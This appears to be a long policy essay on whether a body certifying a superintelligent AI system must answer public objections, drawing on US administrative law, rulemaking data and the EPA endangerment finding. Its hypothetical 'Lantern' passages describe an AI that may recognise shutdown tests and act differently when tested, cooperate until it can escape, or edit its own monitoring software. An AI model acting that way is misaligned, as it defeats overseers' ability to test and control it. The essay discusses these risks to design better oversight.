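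The same court became more deferential in *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008). One commentator, quoted in *NEPA's Scientific and Information Standards*, called that decision "a step back towards deference to the agency experts". In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office responsible for the regulations, issued a rule removing all of them, effective that April. Agencies now follow their own procedures. NEPA itself still requires a detailed study, but the goshawk decision depended heavily on a regulation that no longer exists, so it is probably a weak precedent.

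In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies still more discretion. The D.C. Circuit had found the government's study of a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin too narrow. The justices voted 8–0 to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, although three joined a separate opinion. Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision* quotes Justice Kavanaugh as writing that courts should not "micromanage" an agency's choices about how deep, broad and detailed its study should be, provided they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness".

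It's unclear how new this standard is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says only that the Court may have clarified the standard, modified it or announced a new one. The case was about NEPA, so it does not directly govern replies to comments under other laws, but lawyers defending a certificate would certainly cite it. They would also cite the Court's statement on remedies that a flaw in the study need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study. Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* suggests that this could be an implicit endorsement of leaving approvals in force while agencies fix their mistakes.

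The environmental rule lasted 47 years, but the government could remove it without asking Congress. A law creating a certifying body should therefore contain its own opposing-views rule and its own remedy.

### Three objections to one certificate

Suppose a certifying body proposes to certify that a system called Lantern is controllable, meaning that its operators can shut it down whenever they choose. The evidence is that Lantern complied in all 4,000 shutdown tests, but three people object.

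An engineer writes that every test command in the published logs carries a time stamp that commands in ordinary use lack. She has trained a simple program that reads Lantern's internal activity and distinguishes tests from ordinary use 94% of the time. The 4,000 results may therefore show only how Lantern behaves when it can recognise a test. Her comment easily qualifies as significant because it is specific and relevant, and if she is right, the certificate has lost its main evidence.

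A philosopher writes that a system more intelligent than its operators will eventually get around any control they devise. If this is true, the body should refuse the certificate, so the objection is material. But he gives no fact about Lantern and identifies no step in the evidence that fails, so a court would probably excuse the body for not answering. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), opponents of a nuclear plant in Michigan had raised energy conservation without developing the point, and Justice Rehnquist criticised "cryptic and obscure" references to matters an agency ought to consider. The philosopher could make his objection specific by showing, for instance, that Lantern has permission to edit the software that monitors it. He can do that only if he has access to the system's design, so the rule against vague comments is much harsher when the evidence is secret.

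A novelist writes that the developer trained Lantern on 40,000 pirated books, and attaches the list. Her objection is the most detailed of the three and may well be true, but the body could safely ignore it because it does not bear on whether operators can shut Lantern down. It would become material if she also showed that the developer had told the body it used no pirated books, since much of the safety evidence comes from the same developer.

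An inadequate answer to the engineer might read:

> The Body has carefully considered this comment. Leading experts designed the testing programme, which was extensive and rigorous. The Body remains confident in the results.

The reply never mentions the time stamp. A judge who knows nothing about AI could see that, and would probably send the certificate back. An adequate answer would be something like this:

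> The commenter is correct that the time stamp distinguished tests from ordinary use. Staff reproduced her result at 93%. They then removed the time stamp and issued 600 shutdown commands during ordinary work. Her program did no better than chance at picking these out, and Lantern complied every time. The Body no longer relies on the original 4,000 tests. The new results do not rule out a cue that nobody has found, so the certificate now covers only sites with a power cut-off that works without Lantern's cooperation.

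A court would almost certainly accept this, but that would not establish that Lantern is safe. By a standard rule of thumb, a system that passes n tests in a row could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 600 tests that is 0.5%, or about five ignored commands in every 1,000 shutdown commands. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random, so it would miss a system that cooperated until it had a good opportunity to escape. A judge following *Huntsman* would leave all of these questions to the certifying body.

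A more troubling answer lies between these two. The body might respond with an analysis by two of its specialists, who concluded that the engineer's program was detecting differences in the length of commands, which had no effect on Lantern's behaviour. If the analysis was coherent, a judge would probably uphold the certificate under *Marsh*, even if almost every specialist outside the body thought it was wrong. A requirement of scientific consensus would help the engineer here far more than a duty to respond.

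### Agencies, licences and the President

Whether anyone owes the engineer an answer depends on who issues the certificate and in what form. If an agency wrote a general rule allowing any system that passed certain tests to operate, the ordinary duty to respond would apply. But a certificate for Lantern alone looks more like a licence, and the APA treats licensing as a decision about a particular case, outside the notice-and-comment procedure.

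Unless another statute demands a formal hearing, the APA requires very little in such cases. Under section 555(e), an agency must generally give a brief statement of its grounds when it denies an application, but not when it approves one. The developer would therefore be entitled to reasons for a refusal, but the engineer would have no similar right if the agency approved the application. She could still argue, under the State Farm test, that the agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem, if a court would hear her case. By contrast, under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests may be affected by a reactor licence can request a hearing, and a law on superintelligence could provide the same right.

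Even when the certificate takes the form of a rule, the agency might claim the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions, which could be very broad. In March 2025 the Secretary of State declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Some courts have been stricter and asked the government to show that public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". That would not be hard to argue if the certificate were part of a deal with Beijing.

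The good-cause exemption lets an agency skip public comment when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but the agency has to state its reasons. A government that believed a rival was months from building superintelligence could readily cite that as its reason. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to use the exemption, where they lawfully could, to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. If the prohibition were only a regulation, a later administration might try to repeal it the same way. These exemptions remove the comment period but do not by themselves prevent a court from reviewing whether the decision was arbitrary.

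The wording of the statute can prevent even that. The statute in Webster v. Doe (1988) let the CIA director dismiss an employee whenever he should "deem" it necessary or advisable. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review that judgment under the APA, though they could hear constitutional claims. A law allowing certification whenever an official deems a system safe would risk the same result.

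Giving the decision to the President would remove the duty to answer objections. The Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA, and that courts need an express statement from Congress before they can review a President's use of a statutory power for abuse of discretion. A challenger could still claim that the President had violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but could not win merely because nobody had answered the engineer's objection. To bind the President, Congress would have to write the duty into law and authorise a court to enforce it, and both steps would probably be disputed on constitutional grounds.

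### Secret evidence

Much of the evidence about Lantern might be classified, and judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the other side. The law gives some protection to people whose property is at stake. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. A developer who had already built a data centre might make a similar argument, but the engineer has no property in the dispute.

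The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, offers a partial model. It can appoint outside lawyers and technical experts with security clearances to argue points that the government might leave out. A statute could give objectors a cleared advocate with access to the whole safety case. The engineer would have to trust an advocate who could not tell her everything, but this would still be much better than relying on a judge who has heard only one side.

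### Private verifiers under California's new laws

California has come closest to giving private AI verifiers an official role. Its governor signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a verifier to answer objections from outsiders.

SB 813 requires a state agency to publish, by the start of 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one, and an assessment is not a state endorsement. A verifier may be paid by the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its methods, but may redact trade secrets and security matters. The law's sponsor, through Sen. McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

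The bill was originally much closer to a certification scheme. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm done by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's drafts, also shows a version in which certification created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both provisions. Under the final law, the fact that an audit met the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

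That was a sensible change. If Lantern injured someone, the victim's lawyers could try to show the jury that the verifier had received the engineer's objection and discarded it, which gives verifiers and their clients some reason to take objections seriously. But a lawsuit can come only after the harm, and only if there is still a court to hear it.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates audits of whether AI companies have the controls that state law requires. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires each audit report to describe its limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. This comes fairly close to an admission of remaining doubt. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited. Members of the public can report an auditor's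 misconduct to the state, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the register. The engineer could use this route to complain that an auditor was dishonest, but not to make an honest auditor explain a technical judgment.

AB 1405 also allows the state agency to write regulations under California's administrative procedure law, which requires an agency to summarise each objection to a proposed regulation and explain any refusal to make a change. The agency would therefore have to answer objections to its rules on how auditors register, but auditors would not have to answer objections to their judgments of the systems.

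The federal APA would not bind a private verifier either, because it covers only authorities of the US government. If a federal agency adopted a private certificate as its own decision, objectors could challenge that adoption. Otherwise, a legislature would have to make the duty to respond a condition of becoming a verifier, and give somebody the power to suspend a certificate when a verifier breached that duty.

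### Who could bring a case

Constitutional limits on who can sue would make even a well-drafted duty harder to enforce. The most helpful precedent for objectors is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had exempted too much methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, from an international ban. The D.C. Circuit let the group sue on evidence that the exemption would give about one person in 200,000 skin cancer over a lifetime. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so at least two of them would be expected to develop it.

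A 1% chance that Lantern would kill everyone would be 2,000 times larger, and the injury would be much worse than a treatable cancer. But the group could support its estimate with decades of data on ozone and disease, whereas estimates for superintelligence come mostly from expert judgment. The Supreme Court has also become less receptive to such claims since then. In Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), it rejected a claim that relied on the statistical likelihood that some of a group's members would be harmed.

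Congress can ease the problem but not remove it. It can give people a procedural right, which relaxes the requirement that harm be imminent, but the Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that a statutory violation alone is not enough of an injury to sue in federal court. These limits apply to federal courts, not agencies, so Congress could create an appeals board inside the government, allow any qualified scientist to bring a case there, and let the board suspend a certificate until the certifying body had answered.

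### A treaty body

The methyl bromide case also shows how little a US court could do about a certificate from an international body. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned methyl bromide, and its member states decided together which uses to exempt. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the EPA had allowed more than those decisions permitted. The D.C. Circuit held that the decisions were not law enforceable in US courts. A decision by treaty members to let a superintelligence project proceed would have a similar status, unless Congress wrote it into domestic law.

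Suing the treaty body itself would probably also fail. A 1945 statute gives designated international organisations the same immunity in US courts as foreign governments. Since Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), this immunity has not fully covered commercial activity, but certifying a superintelligence is hardly commercial. The engineer could not go to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

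The treaty would have to impose the duty and provide a court to enforce it. The European Union's treaties do something similar. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 263 lets the EU's courts annul acts that fail to do so. Private parties can generally challenge only acts that are addressed to them or affect them directly and individually, which environmental groups have rarely been able to show. A superintelligence treaty that copied these articles would therefore need to add that anyone who submitted a significant objection could bring a case.

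## What rulemaking data show about reversals, delay and mass comments

Federal judges uphold an agency's reasoning more often than not, but the odds depend partly on which judges hear the case. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) tested whether hard-look review works as a neutral check on agencies. They collected 653 appeals court cases from 1996 to 2006 challenging agency decisions as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The decisions came from the EPA or the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions.

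Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, classified a decision as liberal if a company challenged it and as conservative if a union or public interest group did. They also read every case and corrected the few that this method misclassified. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold 72% of the liberal decisions and 55% of the conservative ones. Republican appointees voted to uphold 58% of the liberal decisions and 72% of the conservative ones.

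The gap was widest when all three judges came from the same party, and much smaller on mixed panels. All-Democratic panels upheld liberal decisions at a rate 43 percentage points higher than conservative ones, while all-Republican panels upheld them at a rate 29 points lower. Because courts assign judges to panels at random, the quality of the agencies' answers is unlikely to explain these gaps. Superintelligence might not divide judges along the same lines, since people from both parties have called for a prohibition. But if a legislature set up an appeals board for certificates, it could easily require every panel to be mixed.

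These figures cover every kind of complaint about an agency's reasoning. Nobody seems to have counted how often courts accept the complaint that an agency left a comment unanswered. Levin notes that the duty to answer comments has drawn little professional commentary. The best guide is probably still Herz's impression, from a single year of cases, that such complaints usually fail.

Some legal challenges succeed. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had failed to respond to comments on a rule on companies buying back their own shares and to analyse the rule's costs and benefits properly. The Commission later did not oppose a motion to cancel the rule, according to the order on FindLaw, and the court cancelled it.

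The D.C. Circuit struck down a Department of Energy rule on the efficiency of commercial boilers in the same year, in *American Public Gas Association v. DOE*. The court had already sent the rule back once for a better answer to comments that attacked a key assumption. The department's second answer was still inadequate, and the court held that the department should have let people comment on the new evidence in it. The good answer to the engineer in the Lantern example has the same weakness, because it relies on 600 tests that no outsider had seen. A certifying body that answers an objection with new tests should take another round of objections, at least on those tests.

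Agencies rarely lose a rule entirely when a court sends it back. The law professor William Jordan traced the rules that the D.C. Circuit remanded between 1985 and 1995. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) reports his finding that the agency recovered none of what it wanted in only five of 61 cases. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's 1990 study of agency decisions in the appeals courts is usually cited for the finding that challengers obtained major changes after about 40% of remands. The two findings are compatible, because an agency can make a major change and still get part of what it wanted. An objector who won a remand would have a fair chance of changing the certificate, but would more often get a better explanation of the same decision.

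### Why win rates cannot show that good answers protect a decision

Agencies write their longest answers to objections when they expect a lawsuit. Comparing how often courts overturn rules with long answers and rules with short ones therefore can't show a certifying body whether fuller answers would make its decisions less likely to be overturned.

*When Will They Listen?*, a study of public comments on rules with large economic effects, provides direct evidence of this. Agencies replied in much more detail to comments on a rule's legal basis than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy because of those legal comments. The agencies and the commenters were probably both preparing for court.

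This can mislead badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agency issues 100 contested rules and 900 routine ones, and that answering every objection reduces the risk of losing in court for both kinds.

| | Overturned after full answers | Overturned after short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contested rules | 27 of 90 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Routine rules | 2 of 100 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
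| All rules | 29 of 190 (15%) | 37 of 810 (5%) |

Full answers help in each of the first two rows. In the last row, rules with full answers look three times as likely to fail, but only because nearly half of them were contested, compared with about 1% of the rules with short answers. Real data could also mislead in the other direction if, for instance, the most competent agencies wrote both the best rules and the fullest answers.

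Court records also leave out most rules. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* examined all 90 of the EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants and found that courts had reviewed only 8%, or about seven. If a convincing answer persuades an opponent not to sue, it has worked, but it doesn't show up in the agency's win rate. A proper test would randomly assign extra staff for answering comments to half of a group of rules with similar stakes. No agency seems to have tried this, so the claim that the duty makes a decision harder to overturn rests on legal doctrine and individual cases, with very little statistical support.

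### Does the duty slow agencies down?

Administrative lawyers have long worried that the duty to answer critics makes agencies slow. In the classic statement of this worry, a 1992 article on what he called the ossification of rulemaking, the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that courts had forced agencies to assemble enormous records and justify everything in writing, and that this work might well be the most time-consuming part of making a rule. Agencies that dreaded the work or feared losing in court would issue fewer rules, take longer over them, abandon more proposals and make policy by less formal means. McGarity also blamed Congress and the White House, but mainly the courts.

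The standard example is car safety, where the federal regulator lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. It largely stopped writing new standards and instead recalled cars that had proved defective. A similar shift in regulating superintelligence would be disastrous, since there might be no chance to recall a defective system.

Yackee and Yackee, a lawyer and a political scientist, examined whether such stories were typical. They identified the proposals that the Department of the Interior published for comment between 1950 and 1990, matched them to 2,718 final rules, and compared the years up to 1975 with the later years, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified. Interior regulates subjects as varied as mining and endangered species, and its main agencies existed throughout the period.

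Most of McGarity's predictions failed. The yearly number of proposals and final rules rose by more than 50%, leaving out the early 1950s, when the department often skipped public comment. Agencies completed 89% of their proposals in the first period and 88% in the second. But rules took longer. Agencies finished about 80% of them within 200 days of the proposal in the first period and only about 40% in the second. The time needed to finish 90% rose from about one year to two. Only 17 rules took five years or more.

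The longer wait may have led the National Park Service to explain its proposals more fully. Their average length grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, though longer proposals are not necessarily better.

Two of their other papers reached similar conclusions. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although this effect seemed to fade or reverse as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and again found agencies issuing numerous rules.

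In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) replied that Yackee and Yackee had tested the wrong claim. He conceded that agencies can issue routine rules quickly, and that he and others had often described the problem too broadly. In his view, ossification affects the hundred or so rules a year that have a very large economic impact. He also objected that Yackee and Yackee had started measuring too late, since much of the work comes before an agency publishes its proposal. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules in which the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and another year and a half afterwards.

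Pierce extrapolated from that ratio that most of the Interior rules had really taken six to eight years. That inference is doubtful, because rules on toxic air pollutants are much harder to write than most rules about national parks. He also described the slowdown at Interior as relatively small, but the share of rules finished within 200 days had halved, so the figures he was attacking supported his argument more than he noticed.

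Pierce's argument is the stronger one for a certificate. Certifying a superintelligence would be about as far from routine as a decision can be, though he admits that nobody has systematically measured how long the most important rules take. The closest match in the Interior data is probably the listing of endangered species, which depends on disputed science and often provokes a political fight. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished just under 60% of those rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all of its other rules. It is reasonable to expect a contested certificate to take several years, including the work before publication.

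A body also makes up its mind during those early years. Pierce argues that courts have made this worse by striking down final rules that differ too much from the proposal, which leads agencies to try to settle nearly everything before the public sees the proposal. A certifying body could reduce this problem by inviting objections to its test plan before it runs the tests. The engineer might then have spotted the time stamp before anyone ran the 4,000 shutdown tests.

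A body that must give reasons can also act quickly if no court enforces that duty. Pierce cites Jerry Mashaw, a historian of administrative law, on the Steamboat Safety Act of 1852, which Congress passed because boilers kept exploding and killing passengers. The Act set up a board of inspectors that had to state its reasons for every action, but federal courts could not review what it did. Within five years the board had taken the steps needed to make explosions rarer. The inspectors could learn from each explosion and then write a better rule, which was a great advantage over anyone certifying a superintelligence.

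### Who pays for delay

Most of the scholars who worry about ossification treat delay as a failure to protect the public, because when the EPA takes eight years to limit a pollutant, people breathe it for those eight years. Delay by a certifying body instead keeps the prohibition in place. This harms the developer and people with diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, but it protects everyone whom a dangerous one would have killed.

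That makes delay much easier to defend for a certificate than for a pollution limit, as long as the prohibition works. If a less careful project is secretly making progress, each year spent answering objections gives that project another year to work. A developer that expected to wait a decade would also have more reason to lobby for an exemption or move to a country outside the treaty.

The certifying body might also try to avoid the duty. Raso (2015), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found that agencies used legal exemptions to skip procedures such as public comment more often when they were less likely to be sued for doing so. Where the threat of a lawsuit was low, they skipped the procedures for more than 90% of rules. An engineer who can't sue poses little threat, so a certifying body would have good reason to claim an exemption, or to approve a project through many small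 permissions that never trigger the duty. In an earlier study, Raso had found little sign of agencies replacing rules with informal guidance documents. Using an exemption seems to be the stronger temptation, and a law could remove it by stating that no exemption applies.

People who oppose superintelligence under any conditions could also use the delay to prevent a decision, by continually filing new objections. A legislature would probably respond by setting a deadline, which is reasonable as long as the certificate is refused if the body misses it. If the certificate took effect automatically instead, a developer could obtain it just by keeping the body busy until the deadline passed.

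### Burying the certifier in detail

Wendy Wagner warns that well-funded groups can bombard an agency with comments, which is part of a broader problem she calls "information capture". A company can influence a decision without bribing officials or promising them jobs, by submitting so much technical material that groups with less money can no longer follow the argument. The agency can't safely ignore any of it, and nothing in the ordinary procedure penalizes the company for filing too much.

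Commenters openly write with lawsuits in mind. The issue brief *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026) explains how to draft comments aimed at "supporting or even spurring legal challenges" to a final rule. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), an advocacy group that tracks federal environmental policy, says in *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* that companies and large environmental organisations write long, detailed comments partly to offer real suggestions and partly to prepare a lawsuit.

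Gehrke and Paz, in *SCOTUS Scrutiny and the Future of Public Commenting*, also for EDGI, expected this to get worse after *Ohio*. They predicted longer and vaguer comments, more lawsuits, and agencies moving money from research to lawyers and comment readers. The one benefit they saw was that agencies might have to read more carefully the sensible comments they used to dismiss as not technical enough. Both the harms and the benefit are plausible, but they offer no figures for either.

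With a certificate, an overwhelming volume of material is more likely to come from the developer's own evidence than from public comments. Suppose the safety case for Lantern ran to 60,000 pages. An objector who read 50 pages an hour would need 1,200 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, to read it once. The developer could bury a fatal weakness on page 41,000 and truthfully say that it had disclosed it. To make this harder, the certifying body could limit the length of the main argument, require the developer to show exactly which evidence supports each claim, and pay a few independent teams to read everything.

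### Millions of comments

According to the Federalist Society's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, people who work on regulations consider about a hundred comments a very strong response. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign responsible for about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a 19-year-old student used software that made up names to file 7.7 million on the other side.

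Mass comment campaigns have little effect on what rules contain. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* describes a study of about 1,000 campaigns directed at 21 proposed EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The agency dealt with most of the comments as the procedure required, but the campaigns did not change the substance of the final rules. *Lost in the Flood*, a working paper by Balla, Beck and colleagues, suggests this is because campaign letters generally say whether the writer supports or opposes a rule and contain little legal, economic or scientific information.

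By contrast, *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests for a different policy. The 42% is a share of issues, not letters, so it isn't directly comparable with the result for campaigns. Still, agencies are probably more likely to act on an argument that only one person makes than on a slogan sent by a million people.

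The duty to respond encourages this, because a million copies of one letter raise the same points as a single copy. Mendelson (2013) argues in *Should Mass Comments Count?* that agencies should at least respond briefly to mass comments, and should limit how many identical comments one person can file. In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider using software to find duplicates, publishing one sample of a mass letter, and letting people request the removal of comments that someone else filed in their names.

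The level of public support matters more for superintelligence than for most regulations, because the Statement's second condition is strong public buy-in. But a comment file is a poor measure of that support, because commenters are self-selected and some are fictitious. A certifying body should use the file to collect arguments, and someone else should measure public support with proper surveys or a vote.

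### What it costs to read everything

Suppose the Lantern certificate attracts 200,000 comments and a careful reader spends 20 minutes on each. Reading them all would take about 67,000 hours, or 37 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. A staff of 40 could do it in about 11 months, not counting the time to write answers.

Grouping the comments by argument greatly reduces the work. Suppose 190,000 of them are copies of 50 form letters and 10,000 are original. Software can match the copies, which leaves 10,050 texts to read. That takes 3,350 hours, or less than two person-years. If those texts contain 400 distinct significant objections and each needs 40 hours of expert work to answer, the answers take another 16,000 hours. The whole job takes about 11 person-years, most of it spent answering objections, and the same 40 people could finish in a little over three months.

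The saving depends on the software putting every comment in the right group. The engineer might have used a campaign's form letter and added two sentences at the end about the time stamp. A program that looked for near-identical texts would put her letter with the copies, where nobody would read it. Checking a random 1% of the copies would take over 600 hours and have only a 1% chance of finding her letter. It would be much better for the software to pick out every passage that differs from the form letter. If 5% of the copies had such additions and each took two minutes to read, a person could check them all in about 320 hours.

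Grouping by subject can lose her objection in a less obvious way. If 3,000 people write that the tests are unreliable, the body may answer them all with a general defence of its testing that never mentions the time stamp. To prevent this, the body could publish its list of groups, tell each commenter which group their comment is in, and let them challenge that placement.

Even if the software missed only 1% of significant objections, and only one person had raised each of the 400, the body would miss four of them on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing none would be 0.99^400, or about 2%. The software will almost certainly catch an argument that hundreds of people make, so the missed objections would mainly be those of the lone expert whom the duty is supposed to protect.

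### Comments written by machines

Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, regards language software as a powerful way for agencies to handle mass comments, but warns that it brings its own risks. Such software can also write the comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho and submitted them to the federal government. They made up more than half of the comments received on the proposal. The people he tested did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from comments by humans. He then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

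Today's models write far better, which undermines the calculation above. They can word each of 200,000 letters differently, so software that looks for copies would find none. Software that grouped letters by meaning could still handle the letters if they all made the same few arguments.

Thousands of different technical objections would be much harder to handle. Whoever sorts objections has to assume that each one is correct, so an invented flaw in Lantern's shutdown system would pass the test of significance as easily as a real one. If the body received 10,000 such objections and each took 40 hours to answer, it would need 222 person-years. A developer's opponents could file false objections to stall the certificate, and the developer could file them to hide a few real ones.

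The body could ask technical objectors to identify themselves and supply something it can check quickly, such as the program the engineer used to separate tests from ordinary use. If the body could dismiss a fabricated objection in half an hour, 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or less than three person-years. Asking for this evidence would be harder on people who have found a problem but lack the means to demonstrate it, so the body should offer to run the check for them when they can describe it precisely.

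The certifying body should not ban comments written by AI, because an AI might find a dangerous flaw that every human reviewer had missed. The body should be much stricter about the AI that sorts the comments. It should not use a model from the developer under review, and human experts should read every technical objection that the software marks to be set aside.

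## Three safety findings made under the duty

Win rates can't show whether answering objections makes a finding sounder, so this section examines what happened to the objections in three American cases. Each case involved a disputed prediction about danger, and the agency had to publish replies to its critics. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger human health, a finding it revoked in 2026. In 1998 the EPA certified that a repository in New Mexico would contain nuclear waste for 10,000 years. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a revised reactor design over the written objection of one of its engineers.

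### The endangerment finding of 2009

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles if, in its judgment, they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases under this provision, and in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) the Supreme Court rejected its reasons. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) recounts that the agency could then avoid regulating only by determining that the gases do not contribute to climate change or by giving a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they do.

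On 7 December 2009 the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. It drew on its own experts, the National Academies and the wider scientific community, according to *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026). Because this was a finding of danger, a mistake would have led to unnecessary regulation, whereas a mistaken certificate for a superintelligence would remove a protection that people needed.

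The EPA received more than 380,000 comments on its proposal, about 370,000 of them from mass campaigns. It published its replies in 11 volumes arranged by subject. Critics argued that the temperature records were unreliable, that natural variation could explain the warming, and that climate models could not support a forecast of harm. They also complained that the EPA had taken its science from summaries by the IPCC and other bodies instead of judging the evidence itself. The EPA replied that these bodies had reviewed the research more thoroughly than its own staff could, and that it had made its own judgment about what their conclusions meant for public health.

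In March 2009 Alan Carlin, an economist at the EPA, wrote a long critique of the draft evidence. His manager refused to forward it to the staff preparing the finding and told him by email that his comments "do not help the legal or policy case". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made the emails public that June. Most climate scientists would have rejected Carlin's arguments, so the EPA could have answered them with little difficulty. His manager instead gave critics a reason to doubt an otherwise strong record by holding them back.

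More objections arrived after the decision. Someone had hacked the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and opponents of the finding claimed that the messages showed scientists manipulating data. Critics had also found errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Ten petitions asked the EPA to reconsider. The EPA denied all ten and published a "3-volume, roughly 360-page" response covering every significant claim in them (EPA, 2010). The agency accepted that the glacier date was wrong but pointed out that the finding did not depend on it.

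The D.C. Circuit upheld both the finding and the denial of the petitions in Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA (2012). Industry challengers left much of the evidence undisputed but argued that too much uncertainty remained. The judges replied that the Act calls for a precautionary judgment, which an agency can make before the science is certain. They added that the EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" every time it addressed a scientific question. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a related dispute about factories and power plants but declined to review the finding.

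The long record made later challenges easier to resist, because anyone could look up how the EPA had answered the same objections before. In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute tried to have the finding withdrawn under a law on the quality of government information. Environmental Defense Fund (2019), which supported the finding, replied that the EPA had already considered and rejected the institute's arguments in the original rulemaking and again on reconsideration, and that the D.C. Circuit had also heard the matter.

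The finding survived the lawsuit even though the EPA's own inspector general concluded in 2011 that the agency had not fully followed the government's peer-review requirements for the technical document behind it. The EPA disagreed about which requirements applied, and the inspector general did not examine whether the science was correct.

The best evidence that the finding was sound came from outside the EPA. In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the subject again and concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had become stronger since 2009. A later administration still revoked the finding, even though the EPA had answered critics' objections and won in court, and the science had held up.

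### The repeal of 2026

The EPA proposed the repeal on 1 August 2025, mainly on the legal ground that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles because of climate change. It also argued that the science was too uncertain to support the 2009 finding, relying on a Department of Energy report by the Climate Working Group, five scientists whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked.

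The public had 52 days to comment. National Law Review's *EPA Issues Final Rule Eliminating GHG Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports about 572,000 comments, and more than 600 people testified at four days of hearings. The National Academies submitted their new 135-page assessment. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler organised a rebuttal by 85 experts, and 114 public health researchers filed another.

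Some of the criticisms were easy to check. The epidemiologist Kristie Ebi, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*, said that the Energy Department report correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide in the air, but left out her results on nutrition. At doubled carbon dioxide, wheat and rice had about 10% less protein and 30% less of the B vitamins. A judge could have understood why that omission matters without being a climate scientist.

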